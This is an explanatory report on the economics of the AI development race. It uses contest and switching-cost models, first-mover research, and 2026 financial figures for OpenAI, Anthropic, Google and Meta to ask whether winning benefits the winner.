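# Does winning an AI development race benefit the winner?

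## What counts as winning, and how to measure the benefit

An AI development race is a competition among companies, or among states, to be the first to build the most capable artificial intelligence. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States. They compete with frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The states most often discussed are the United States and China. People who talk about a race usually assume that winning it benefits the winner. But they mean different things by winning, and they compare the winner with different things, so accounts of the same race can reach opposite conclusions about whether it is worthwhile.

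### Who is racing, and for what

Companies are racing mostly for a larger market share and the profit that comes with it, and states for economic and military power. In most accounts, both are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all human cognitive work. Definitions of AGI differ. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines it as AI that matches the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a stricter definition, under which AI must match them in every cognitive domain. Superintelligence would be far more capable than AGI.

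American politicians have readily adopted the language of a race. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that the government set up a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. The 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and an August 2026 essay in which Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stresses the importance of speeding up American innovation and slowing geopolitical rivals. Arguments about the race tend to mix company interests with the national interest. OpenAI, for instance, has opposed certain rules on copyrighted material, arguing that they would hurt the United States in its race with China.

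Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the steps of the argument for a national race in order to dispute them. According to the argument, AGI would automate most or all labour. Large groups of AGI systems working together would then speed up economic growth and technological progress, and economic superiority would turn into military superiority. The last step is a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough for complete world domination. A state that believes all this has a strong reason to hurry, and an even stronger one if it thinks its rival believes it too.

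It is unclear whether the rival is racing to AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that an actor is doing so when its main motive in frontier AI is to get there faster than others. In 2025, they did not think a race to AGI was under way by that definition. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, still find that China does not appear bent on racing to superintelligence. A country can compete hard in AI, sell a lot of it and want to be good at it without racing to superintelligence.

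### Races with a finish line and races without one

Economists have modelled two rather different kinds of race. One is the patent race, which ends when a firm gets the patent. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) studies a patent race in which two firms must complete two stages of research, and chance affects how quickly each succeeds. The leader works harder than the follower, and if the follower catches up, both work harder still.

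A perpetual race has no such moment. Hörner's *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead* (2004) models two firms that innovate repeatedly, and measures the lead by the difference in how many innovations each has introduced. The firms invest either when they are far enough ahead to put the rival out of reach for a long time, or when they are behind and want to regain the lead. Competition in this model is not generally fiercest when the firms are level. By contrast, *Understanding Perpetual R&D Races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2008) reports an experiment with human players in which investment peaked when rivals were close. In most versions of the experiment, one player became an entrenched leader. In the theory they were testing, small changes in the parameters determined whether competition continued or gave way to lasting leadership.

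A lead of one day can win the whole prize if the race has a finish line. Without one, the leader's reward accumulates for as long as it stays ahead, so the value of the lead depends on how long it lasts.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were all at OpenAI when they wrote *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), note that much of the discussion assumes the AI race has a definite endpoint. They regard the case for one as speculative. It would take a sudden jump in capability, or progress so fast that no one could ever catch the first company to pull away. Otherwise AI development may be a perpetual race, in which companies would still have reason to hurry, especially when the gap between them is small. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the word "race" more strictly. They say a race needs a clearly defined goal, and point out that nobody speaks of a GDP race. The only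 goal they can find that would qualify is a decisive strategic advantage.

Reaching AGI is a poor definition of winning, because nobody agrees on what counts as reaching it. Rendall and colleagues mention a few writers who maintain that AGI has already arrived. If those writers are right, reaching it has not let any company or country dominate the rest. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay arguing against building AGI and superintelligence, argues that getting an obedient AGI first is not enough to win, since others can go on to build their own. The winner would also have to stop them, and it is far from obvious how. The essay also says that an agreement or an outside force could halt the race, the racers could destroy each other's capacity to continue, or several of them could reach superintelligence at about the same time, in which case it suggests the winner may be the AI.

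Companies face a more ordinary version of the same problem. Lieberman and Montgomery (2012), in *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, point out that one has to ask whether a firm was first to create the technology, to sell a product, or to build up the market. A laboratory that trains a powerful model but waits six months to release it could easily be first to create the technology and second to sell a product.

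Economic profit is probably the most meaningful reward for going first, but most studies use market share because it is easier to observe. The two measures can give quite different results, since a developer can gain a large market share while losing money on every customer. In this report, a first-mover advantage is what the first to develop or release a technology gains over those who come later *because* it was first. Lieberman warns in the encyclopedia entry *First mover advantage* that a pioneer may do well because of the same skills that let it get there early. If the laboratory with the best researchers releases the best model first and then makes the most money, some of that money comes from having better researchers, and the laboratory would have earned it without being first.

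### Three comparisons

Even after defining winning and putting a number on it, we still have to decide what to compare that number with. The word "benefit" covers at least three comparisons.

An invented example makes them easier to separate. If two developers both work without hurry, each gets 90. If they race, the winner gets 100 and the loser gets 60, but racing takes 20 from each, leaving the winner with 80 and the loser with 40. The 20 might reflect duplicated work, inflated salaries, accidents or anything else that comes with hurrying.

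The prize gap is the winner's payoff minus the loser's, which here is 40. The net benefit of winning is the winner's payoff after all costs of the race, minus what it would have had without a race. The winner has 80 after those costs and would have had 90 without a race, so its net benefit is minus 10, and it is worse off for having raced despite its wide margin over the loser.

The third comparison applies to a developer that has not yet raced and does not know who will win. It has to use expected value, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. At even odds, that is half of 80 plus half of 40, or 60.

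| Comparison | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Winner against loser (prize gap) | 80 − 40 | 40 |
| Winner against a world without a race (net benefit of winning) | 80 − 90 | −10 |
| Entrant's expected payoff at even odds | ½ × 80 + ½ × 40 | 60 |

A little algebra shows why these come apart. Write *W* for the value of winning, *L* for the value of losing, *U* for unhurried development, *c* for what racing costs each side and *p* for the chance of winning. Then:

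- prize gap = (*W* − *c*) − (*L* − *c*) = *W* − *L*
- net benefit of winning = *W* − *c* − *U*
- entrant's expected payoff = *pW* + (1 − *p*)*L* − *c*

The cost of racing cancels out of the first line if it is the same for both sides. If the cost rises from 20 to 50, the winner is left with 50 and the loser with 10. The prize gap is still 40, but the winner is now 40 short of the 90 it would have had without a race. The gap therefore doesn't reflect the waste, however large it gets. If the cost falls to 5, the winner ends up with 95 and gains from racing. The break-even cost in this example is 10.

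Even if racing were free, the two developers here would get less on average by racing than if both took their time. The two prizes total 160, and they would have had 180 between them if neither had rushed.

Whether an expected payoff of 60 justifies racing depends on what the entrant's rival will do. If nobody will race when the entrant stays out, staying out yields a certain 90, so the entrant should stay out. If the rival will race regardless, staying out means taking second place without spending resources on the race, which is worth 60. The entrant is then indifferent at even odds, and should race if its chance of winning is any better.

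Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a similar example with different numbers to show how supporters of racing see the world. A side that races alone gets 4 and the other side gets 0. If neither races, both get 3, and if both race, both get 2. They note that only the order of these numbers matters. In this example, a side that races alone does better than it would have done without a race, so the net benefit of winning is positive, whereas in the example above it is negative. Winning beats losing in both examples, so pointing out how terrible it would be to lose, as a good part of the public argument does, cannot show which example is closer to the truth.

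### Where an advantage might come from

Askell and colleagues give three reasons why *W* might be larger than *L*. A company that can patent its innovations or keep them secret can go on selling a better product than anyone else. It can also create switching costs, which are what a customer loses in money, time or habit by moving to another supplier. And it can acquire scarce resources, such as hardware, data and research talent, before its competitors do. All of these advantages are worth more if late movers cannot catch up quickly.

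The list comes from business research that long predates today's AI industry. Askell and colleagues cite *First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988), which reviewed the theoretical and empirical literature and found three main sources of advantage. The first is technological leadership, which a firm gets from patents, research races or production experience. The second is acquiring scarce assets before rivals can, and the third is buyers' switching costs. *Entry Timing Advantages*, a review of later research on when firms enter markets, says this classification became the most widely accepted. Lieberman and Montgomery later added a fourth source, network effects, where a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it.

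Lieberman and Montgomery's 1988 paper also lists the disadvantages of moving first, which benefit later entrants. Followers can free-ride on what the pioneer has spent, and they can wait until it is clearer which technology works and what buyers want. A major shift in technology can open a new way into the market, and the pioneer may be slow to adapt when conditions change. Their 2012 chapter recommends being suspicious of anyone who cites a first-mover advantage without naming a plausible mechanism.

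Askell and colleagues give a similar list for AI and add that a follower has more certainty about regulation. But while Lieberman and Montgomery count breaks in the technology among the pioneer's problems because they let newcomers in, Askell and colleagues think a sudden jump in AI capability increases the first mover's advantage, since the next-best system might be years behind. Both can be right, because the effect depends on whether the company that makes the jump was already ahead.

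Askell and colleagues concede that the late mover's advantages can outweigh the first mover's, and that a first-mover advantage in AI may not exist. They don't predict whether it will, but analyse what they call more pessimistic scenarios, in which there is at least a moderate advantage to being first. If there is little or no advantage, companies have less reason to cut corners for speed. People who cite the paper as showing that AI companies are bound to race to the bottom on safety leave out its assumption that being first brings an advantage.

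The first mover can also lose by hurrying. If it releases an unsafe product, it can lose its reputation and may face lawsuits and burdensome regulation. These losses fall on the winner itself, so they belong in its payoff. Other harms, which economists call externalities, fall on people who neither made nor bought the product. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault, which put pedestrians and other drivers at risk along with the people in the cars. Unless the law makes the company pay for such harm, it does not reduce the winner's payoff, and a race can then be good for the winner and bad for everyone else. A very large disaster would hurt the company and its customers too, but the company may still give it too little weight.

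Askell and colleagues define a technological race as a competition in which the largest reward goes to whoever comes first. This definition only compares the prizes, so it leaves open whether anyone gains from the race as a whole. They write that if competitors keep cutting safety spending to keep up with each other, winning could end up "barely of net positive value", even after counting all the winner's advantages, including a good reputation, captured data and talent, and customers who find it costly to leave. They add in a footnote that the winner might think its own system worse than no system at all, and have built it anyway because it expected a rival's to be worse still.

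## Securing data, chips and researchers early, and what the bidding costs

A company that gets ahead can use its lead to acquire scarce inputs before its rivals do, which economists call pre-emption. The company gains from this only if it pays less for an input than it is later worth, or if its rivals can't get the input at all.

### When buying early pays

Buying an input for less than it will later be worth is hard when sellers also expect its price to rise. Suppose a chip rents for $4 an hour today and everyone expects it to rent for $7 next year. The owner will ask for close to $7 on any lease covering next year, so the customer gains nothing by signing early. Barney's *Strategic Factor Markets* (1986) concludes that a firm profits from buying an input only if it predicts the input's value better than others do, or gets lucky. Companies that bought AI chips before most people believed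 in AI had that sort of advantage, but it is much harder to get now that sellers read the same forecasts as buyers.

A leader might also buy inputs to keep rivals out. *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Gilbert and Newbery, 1982) shows why it might outbid everybody else. Suppose the leader earns 100 a year alone, but each firm earns 30 if a competitor enters. The competitor would pay up to 30 a year for the input it needs to enter, while the leader would pay up to 70 a year to stop it, even if the leader never used the input. But the leader has to buy every unit that would let somebody in, and buy again whenever someone produces more. The strategy therefore suits patents better than chips, since Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, keeps making more.

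### Data from users

User data is the one scarce input a leader doesn't have to bid for, because its users supply it. Records of how people use a model show what they want from it, which answers they accept and where it fails. The developer can use these records to train a better model, which attracts more users and so produces more records. If nothing slowed this loop, the first developer to gain a large following would become impossible to catch.

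Diminishing returns slow the leader's gains from extra data. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) measured how a language model's prediction error falls as its training text grows. Their formula implies that doubling the text cuts the error by only about 6%. If a leader always has 100 more units of data than its follower, its error is about 6% lower when they have 200 and 100 units, but only about 1% lower when they have 1,100 and 1,000. The formula describes general text. Records of use may improve a model more per word, but it would be surprising if they didn't also have diminishing returns.

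Search engines have had a loop like this for much longer, and the evidence from them is mixed. *Search Engines and Data Retention* (Chiou and Tucker, 2017) found little sign that results got less accurate when search engines cut the time for which they kept users' records. *Complementarities in Learning from Data* (Schaefer and Sapi, 2023) used data from Yahoo and found that results for a query improved as more people searched for it, and improved faster when the search engine had more data on the people searching.

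Hagiu and Wright's *Data-enabled Learning, Network Effects, and Competitive Advantage* (2023) models when learning from customer data protects a leader. It separates learning across users, where one customer's data improves the product for everybody, from learning within a user, where the product gets better for a customer the more that customer uses it. Learning across users creates a network effect, while learning within a user makes the customer reluctant to leave even if nobody else uses the product. How much the leader benefits depends on the shape of the learning curve, how much more data it starts with, and what customers believe about each firm's prospects. A head start should matter most when the leader has learned a lot and the follower has barely begun, and it hardly matters once both have reached the flat part of the curve.

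In an article for managers, *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage* (2020), Hagiu and Wright use the example of smart thermostats, which need only a few days to learn what temperatures a household likes. Years of accumulated data therefore give a manufacturer little advantage over a newcomer. Hagiu and Wright also advise asking how quickly the data goes out of date, and whether rivals can buy it or copy the improvements that come from it.

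By these tests, the data advantage of an AI leader looks fairly weak. Reddit sold access to its users' posts to both Google and OpenAI in 2024, so neither company shut the other out. OpenAI and Anthropic tell business customers that they don't train on those customers' data by default, and much of Anthropic's growth comes from businesses, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Because it is easy to see whether code works, a developer can also improve its model at programming without any users, by running it against automated tests and learning from the results. The strongest case for a data advantage is probably learning within a user, where an assistant remembers someone's projects and habits.

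### Chips and power

Developers have to bid for computing power, or compute, and recent prices show how much an early contract can save. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* cites a price index from Liquid Compute, a startup building an exchange for computing capacity. On that index, one of Nvidia's B300 chips rented for $4.55 an hour in November 2025 and $7.72 at the end of October 2026. A developer that had fixed the earlier price for 100,000 of these chips would by then have been saving at a rate of about $2.8 billion a year.

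Anthropic had not booked enough computing capacity in advance, so in the third quarter of 2026 it bought $5 billion of it on short-term commitments, which it described as significantly more expensive than multi-year contracts. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave these purchases as the main reason for going from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million in one quarter. Anthropic said it lacked the compute to meet customer demand. Its revenue per dollar spent on compute fell from about $2.10 in the second quarter to about $1.70 in the third.

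Anthropic has also signed seven long contracts worth $630 billion, according to Tully (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, which draws on the prospectus that the company filed in October, before selling shares to the public. Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of this by value, and must pay that share whether or not it uses the capacity. The amended filing of November gives a broader total of $895.4 billion, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. About half of that is due before the end of 2030, and $69.8 billion is due within a year, more than twice Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026.

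Companies that rent chips on long contracts overpay if prices later fall, as they did in November 2026. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* relays a report by The Information in which an unnamed executive said that multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had dropped by 30% to 40% in a few weeks. Eugene Cheah, the head of the AI company Featherless AI, said he had just agreed leases of three to five years at up to 20% below October's average. Hourly rents fell by less, with one index for the B200, another advanced Nvidia chip, down 8.8% over about two weeks.

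聯合新聞網's *周末鬼故事多一則？* reports, again from The Information, that some AI developers have been trying to rent out capacity they no longer need. It also cites TechCrunch as saying that the main price indexes stayed fairly stable, which could mean that the wrong companies held the capacity rather than that there was too much of it overall. However, those indexes mostly track small cloud companies and leave out much of what the largest ones do. An early buyer that must pay $7 an hour for a chip until 2030 is still at a disadvantage if a latecomer gets the same chip for $5. Some contracts limit this risk. NOWnews reports that Anthropic and Google can cancel their agreements with SpaceX at 90 days' notice after an initial period.

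Companies that buy chips outright take a further risk, because nobody is sure how long they will stay useful. Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five at the start of 2025, citing the pace of progress in AI. Meta lengthened its assumption to five and a half years at about the same time. Equipment bought for $28 billion costs about $5 billion a year if it lasts five and a half years, but more than $9 billion a year if it lasts three. A leader that filled its data centres early may be running old chips when a follower opens with new ones. The rise in rents up to October 2026 suggests that scarcity can keep old chips valuable for a while, but this protection disappears if supply catches up.

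Electricity takes longer to secure than chips, so an early claim on it may give a longer-lasting advantage. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that a data centre takes two or three years to build, while new transmission lines in advanced economies take four to eight. Money alone doesn't prevent such delays. Fitzgerald (2026) notes in *Follow the CAPEX* that Microsoft cut its planned capital spending for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity.

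China's developers are the clearest case of rivals who can't get an input, and it was the American government that shut them out. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, a rack of B300 chips that sells for about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly fetched $2.8 million in China. When Washington tightened the rules again in November 2026, data centres in Asia that had counted on Chinese customers tried to sell their spare capacity to American ones. The Business Times reports that the B300's rent had fallen 7% since the end of October, to $7.19. Export controls therefore help American developers in two ways, by keeping competitors short of chips and by making chips cheaper for everyone else. But they help every American developer, including those that are behind, so they don't do much to extend the front-runner's lead over its American rivals.

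### Researchers

When researchers leave for a rival, they take what they know with them, and their old employer's lead shrinks. California, where most of the leading American laboratories are, refuses to enforce nearly all agreements that would stop employees from joining a competitor. Anthropic is the best example of what a company can lose when researchers leave. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and in the third quarter of 2026 it took in about 70% more revenue than OpenAI.

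The bidding for researchers became public in June 2025, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, replied that offers of that size went to a few leaders and weren't simply signing bonuses. Meta also paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI, whose head, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to run its new laboratory. The New York Times reported in July 2025, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had recruited Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, for about $250 million over four years.

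A laboratory that wins a bidding war for a researcher profits only from the part of her value that no rival can match. Suppose she would add $50 million to one laboratory's profits before her pay, and $45 million to another's, perhaps because the first has more chips for her to work with. The bidding stops at just over $45 million, so the first laboratory hires her at that price and keeps about $5 million.

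Offers to a few people also raise the cost of keeping everybody else. The Verge reported in August 2025 that OpenAI was paying about a thousand of its researchers and engineers special bonuses, some worth millions of dollars. An expensive hire may not stay. Wired reported that two researchers went back to OpenAI after less than a month at Meta. In January 2026, two co-founders and another researcher left Thinking Machines Lab, a startup run by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, to return to OpenAI.

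Pay isn't the only thing that decides where people work. The venture capital firm SignalFire, in its *State of Talent Report* (2025), put two-year staff retention at 80% at Anthropic and 64% at Meta, the company that became known for the largest offers. Still, high revenue per employee helps explain why laboratories bid so much. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026 and more than $6.6 million in yearly revenue per employee. Headcount had grown by about 170% in a year and revenue by about 1,200%. Anthropic also said that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of that month's contributions to its code. If AI takes over more of the research, laboratories may bid less for people and even more for chips.

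### How competition uses up the prize

When several companies bid for the same prize, their spending uses up part of its value. Economists call this rent dissipation, where "rent" means profit beyond what a competitive market would allow. The share lost depends on how spending affects the chance of winning.

Gordon Tullock's *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980) contains the standard model, now known as the Tullock contest. Each rival spends money that it can't get back, and its chance of winning is its share of everyone's spending, as if each dollar bought a lottery ticket. Write *V* for the prize, *n* for the number of equal rivals, *x* for what one of them spends and *X* for what they all spend. Then:

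- expected profit = *V* · *x*/*X* − *x*
- a rival stops adding money when one more dollar raises its expected winnings by exactly one dollar, which happens when *V*(*X* − *x*)/*X*² = 1
- since equal rivals spend the same, *X* = *nx*, and so *x* = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*²
- each rival's expected profit is then *V*/*n* − *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*² = *V*/*n*²

Suppose three rivals with equal chances compete for a $900 billion prize, and each spends $200 billion, or $600 billion in total. The winner nets $700 billion and each loser is down $200 billion. Before the contest, each rival's one-in-three chance at the prize is worth $300 billion, so its expected gain after spending is $100 billion. If the three had instead agreed to spend nothing and draw lots, each would have expected $300 billion.

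| Equal rivals for a prize of 900 | Each spends | All spend | Winner nets | Each expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 225 | 450 | 675 | 225 |
| 3 | 200 | 600 | 700 | 100 |
| 5 | 144 | 720 | 756 | 36 |
| 10 | 81 | 810 | 819 | 9 |

As more competitors enter the race, each spends less, so the winner ends up better off, but the expected gain from entering falls almost to zero. Someone who looks only at the winner will therefore overestimate the benefit of racing.

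*Decisiveness* is how strongly a small lead in capability raises the chance of taking the whole prize. An AI race might be more decisive than a lottery, in which the biggest spender can still lose. The model can represent this by raising each rival's spending to a power before working out the shares. With three rivals, a power of 1.5 raises spending to 300 each and reduces expected profit to zero. A company that believes a small lead will grow by itself has good reason to spend as if the contest were highly decisive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to have AI improve itself, along with a claim that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this.

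The extreme case is an all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder always wins and everyone pays what they bid. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) analysed it in *The All-pay Auction with Complete Information*. Rivals who value the prize equally have to bid unpredictably, because anyone who could predict a bid could beat it by a dollar, and each makes zero profit on average. With a prize of 900 and three rivals using the same strategy, the average bid is 300. The winning bid averages 540, so the winner nets 360 on average, compared with 700 for the Tullock winner.

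Rivals are rarely equal. If one company values the prize at 900 and the next at 700, the first can expect to make 200 from the all-pay auction and the others nothing. The 200 is the value of its advantage over its closest rival, as with the researcher who is worth $5 million more to one laboratory than to another.

Companies can also waste a prize by moving too early. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) studies firms deciding when to adopt a technology that gets cheaper over time. Suppose the best time to go first is month 12, when the leader would make 80 and the follower 40, and each month earlier costs the leader 10. If one firm plans to move in month 12, its rival can move in month 11 and make 70 instead of 40. The first firm then has a reason to move in month 10, and so on back to month 8, when the leader makes 40, the same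 as the follower. The threat of pre-emption has eliminated the leader's advantage of 40.

Fudenberg and Tirole prove this for two firms and show that it doesn't hold in general for more. They also find that if a firm gains little enough from pre-empting its rival, both firms can wait and adopt late, which is better for both. An AI developer faces a similar choice when it decides whether to train a model now or wait for cheaper chips and better methods. The loss from moving too early can wipe out a first mover's advantage even if nobody bids up prices.

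### What the accounts show

Nobody knows how much winning the AI race would be worth, but company accounts show roughly what the rivals are spending. Anthropic's figures come from its filings, and Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, publish results every quarter. OpenAI files no public accounts, so outsiders depend on press reports.

The Information, citing people familiar with OpenAI's finances, reports that the company expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, while revenue rises from about $35 billion to about $105 billion (relayed in Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). At the start of 2026, OpenAI expected to burn only $25 billion that year, according to DonanımHaber's *Tahminin yüzde 80 üzerinde* (2026), which also reports that the company still held over $100 billion in cash. OpenAI's 2025 figures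 are somewhat firmer. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, from an audited statement that the writer Ed Zitron published and the Financial Times verified.

ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה* covers Alphabet's results for the third quarter of 2026, and Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* relays the Financial Times's figures for the largest technology companies that quarter. Free cash flow is the cash a company has left from its operations after capital spending, which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips.

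| Third quarter of 2026, in $ billion | Revenue | Result | Capital spending | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 10 | operating loss of about 13.5 | not published | Dina, from the Financial Times |
| Anthropic | 17.0 | operating loss of 0.6 | 0.5 in the first half of 2026 | The Standard and Tully, from filings |
| Alphabet | 127.5 | free cash flow of −9.1 | over 50 | ynet and Finance.ua |
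| Meta | about 201 in all of 2025 | free cash flow of −2.1 | 35 | Finance.ua |

Anthropic's capital spending is tiny because it rents most of its computing power. Its net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026 is a poor measure of the cost of racing, since $94.3 billion of it is an accounting charge that arose mainly from the rise in the company's value. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. Most of the payments on its long contracts are still to come.

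OpenAI and Anthropic don't look much like equal rivals in a Tullock contest. OpenAI's operating loss for the quarter was more than twenty times Anthropic's, and its revenue was smaller. ChatGPT's early start and OpenAI's heavier spending have not so far made it the more profitable company. But one quarter doesn't settle a race, and OpenAI is spending on the assumption that the rewards come later. In July it showed investors a plan to spend $278 billion more cash than it brought in between 2026 and 2030, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. If OpenAI has one chance in three of winning and gets nothing otherwise, the prize would have to be worth more than $834 billion for the plan to pay off. OpenAI has been trying to raise money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so the plan isn't absurd on its own terms.

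The big technology companies are spending far more. According to Fitzgerald, Google plans $195–205 billion of capital spending in 2026 and Meta plans $135–145 billion. With Amazon and Microsoft, the total is $720–740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026) compares the four companies' investment with the cash their businesses produced. In the first nine months of 2025, they invested $257.4 billion of the $401.7 billion in cash they produced. A year later they invested $496.7 billion of $498 billion, and Alphabet and Meta had stopped buying back their own shares.

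Under Tullock's formula, four equal rivals together spend three quarters of the prize, so the four companies' $730 billion of spending implies a prize of about $970 billion. This estimate would be reasonable if the money bought only a chance of winning, but it also buys data centres that earn money now. Google's cloud revenue doubled in a year to $30.7 billion, and some of that growth would have happened without any race. Investors weren't entirely reassured, and the four companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after reporting their results. More than half of that loss was at Alphabet, where growth in search had also slowed.

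The money that racers lose often becomes another company's income. Close to half of OpenAI's costs in 2025 went to Microsoft. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Anthropic computing power and resell its models while competing with it, and Amazon and Google also own part of it. Google therefore makes money if its own models win and still makes some if Anthropic's do. Its prize gap between winning and coming second is smaller than OpenAI's, because OpenAI has no such income if it comes second.

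## Keeping customers: switching costs and habit

OpenAI's spending plan pays off only if many of its present customers stay for the next few years and pay more. That depends partly on switching costs. If leaving a supplier is a nuisance, the supplier can charge a little extra before customers leave, so an early lead in users can turn into profit even after rivals have caught up on quality.

### How an early lead in users becomes profit

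The economist Paul Klemperer set out the standard reasoning with a two-period model in *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (1987). Suppose an AI assistant costs $100 a year to supply, a customer would pay up to $150 a year for it, and switching to another would take time and trouble she values at $30. If rivals offer an equally good assistant for $100 in the second year, her supplier can still charge her up to $130, for a profit of $30, because switching would save her no more than the $30 her time and trouble are worth.

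If rivals are already competing in the first year, they all know that signing her up will be worth $30 later. One offers her the first year for $95, another for $90, and the bidding stops at $70, where the discount cancels the later gain. She pays $200 over the two years, the same as if switching cost nothing. This is rent dissipation again, through discounts instead of spending on chips. Only a supplier that signs her up before it has any rivals can skip the discount and keep the $30.

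| | Price in year 1 | Price in year 2 | Supplier's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No switching cost, rivals from the start | $100 | $100 | 0 |
| Switching cost of $30, rivals from the start | $70 | $130 | 0 |
| Switching cost of $30, no rivals until year 2 | $150 | $130 | $80 |

Of the $80 in the last row, $50 comes from having no competition in the first year. The switching cost adds the other $30, but only if the customer doesn't anticipate it. If she knew that cheaper assistants would arrive next year and that switching would be hard, she would pay no more than $120 in the first year, and the supplier's profit would fall to $50.

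The customer bears the switching cost only once. If she expects to stay for several years, she can weigh it against all the extra money she would pay by staying, so the supplier can overcharge her by roughly $30 in total, not $30 a year. The switching cost also gives the supplier little protection against a much better rival. If another company releases an assistant that is worth $40 more to her at the same $100 price, her supplier has to cut its price to $90 to keep her, and loses money. AI models improve quickly enough for this to happen often.

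Existing customers can also make a supplier slow to compete for new ones. Suppose a supplier has 100 customers, each costing $100 to serve, and another 50 people are about to choose their first assistant. It has to charge everyone the same price. If it charges $130, it makes $3,000 from its existing customers, but all the new ones go to a rival that charges $100. If it matches the rival's price, it makes nothing. It will probably stay at $130 and lose market share, even though it keeps all its existing customers.

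### What makes it hard or easy to leave an AI supplier

A user who switches assistants leaves behind the old one's memory of her projects and conversations. She can ask for a summary of that memory and paste it into the new one, but she is unlikely to carry everything over. Habit can keep her where she is even when switching is easy, since someone who is happy enough with one assistant may never look at another.

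Companies have more to redo when they switch. They have connected a model to their documents and customer records, checked that the connection is secure, and taught their staff to use it. Agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using other software, probably add the most work. Developers write an agent's instructions and tests around one model's behavior. Another model may handle the same instructions differently, so developers have to test everything again.

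*Artificial Intelligence markets*, a brief from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, warns that security concerns could raise switching costs further as agents gain deeper access to companies' systems. It describes the market for models as quite open, with 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. It raises more concerns about the applications people use, where default settings, exclusive deals and bundling can keep customers from leaving.

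Google includes its Gemini assistant in Workspace, its package of office software, and Microsoft does something similar with Copilot. A Workspace customer that prefers another assistant still pays for Gemini unless it also gives up Google's email and document software. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) argues that Google and Microsoft have real lock-in, and that companies selling only AI have very little.

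One reason is that programming interfaces are fairly interchangeable. A developer's software sends text to a model and gets text back, and many suppliers accept requests in much the same form, so switching models can take a few lines of code. Routing services make switching easier. The best known, OpenRouter, offers hundreds of models through one interface, can choose the host for each request by price or speed, and can use another model if the first one fails. It charges a 5.5% fee on the credits customers buy, which is a rough measure of what they pay to be able to switch easily.

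Anthropic also earned about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from metered use, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026). This revenue can shrink as soon as customers send their work to another model. In Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones*, several business leaders say their IT teams avoid long commitments to one model so that they can switch, and technology executives at Wall Street banks say they want to offer their staff several models.

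### How businesses behave

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) measured how much text customers sent to and received from each model, taking most of their data from OpenRouter's public pages, with daily figures for 2025. The leading company changed several times that year. Anthropic's share of use peaked at half in the early months, Google's then rose to just over 40%, and in late August xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took a large share from both with a new coding model. The ten most popular models in December accounted for about 60% of use that month, about 30% in September and none in February, before any of them came out.

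Much of this turnover came from customers switching between models from the same supplier. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet immediately fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose. Use of the leading OpenAI and Google models hardly changed.

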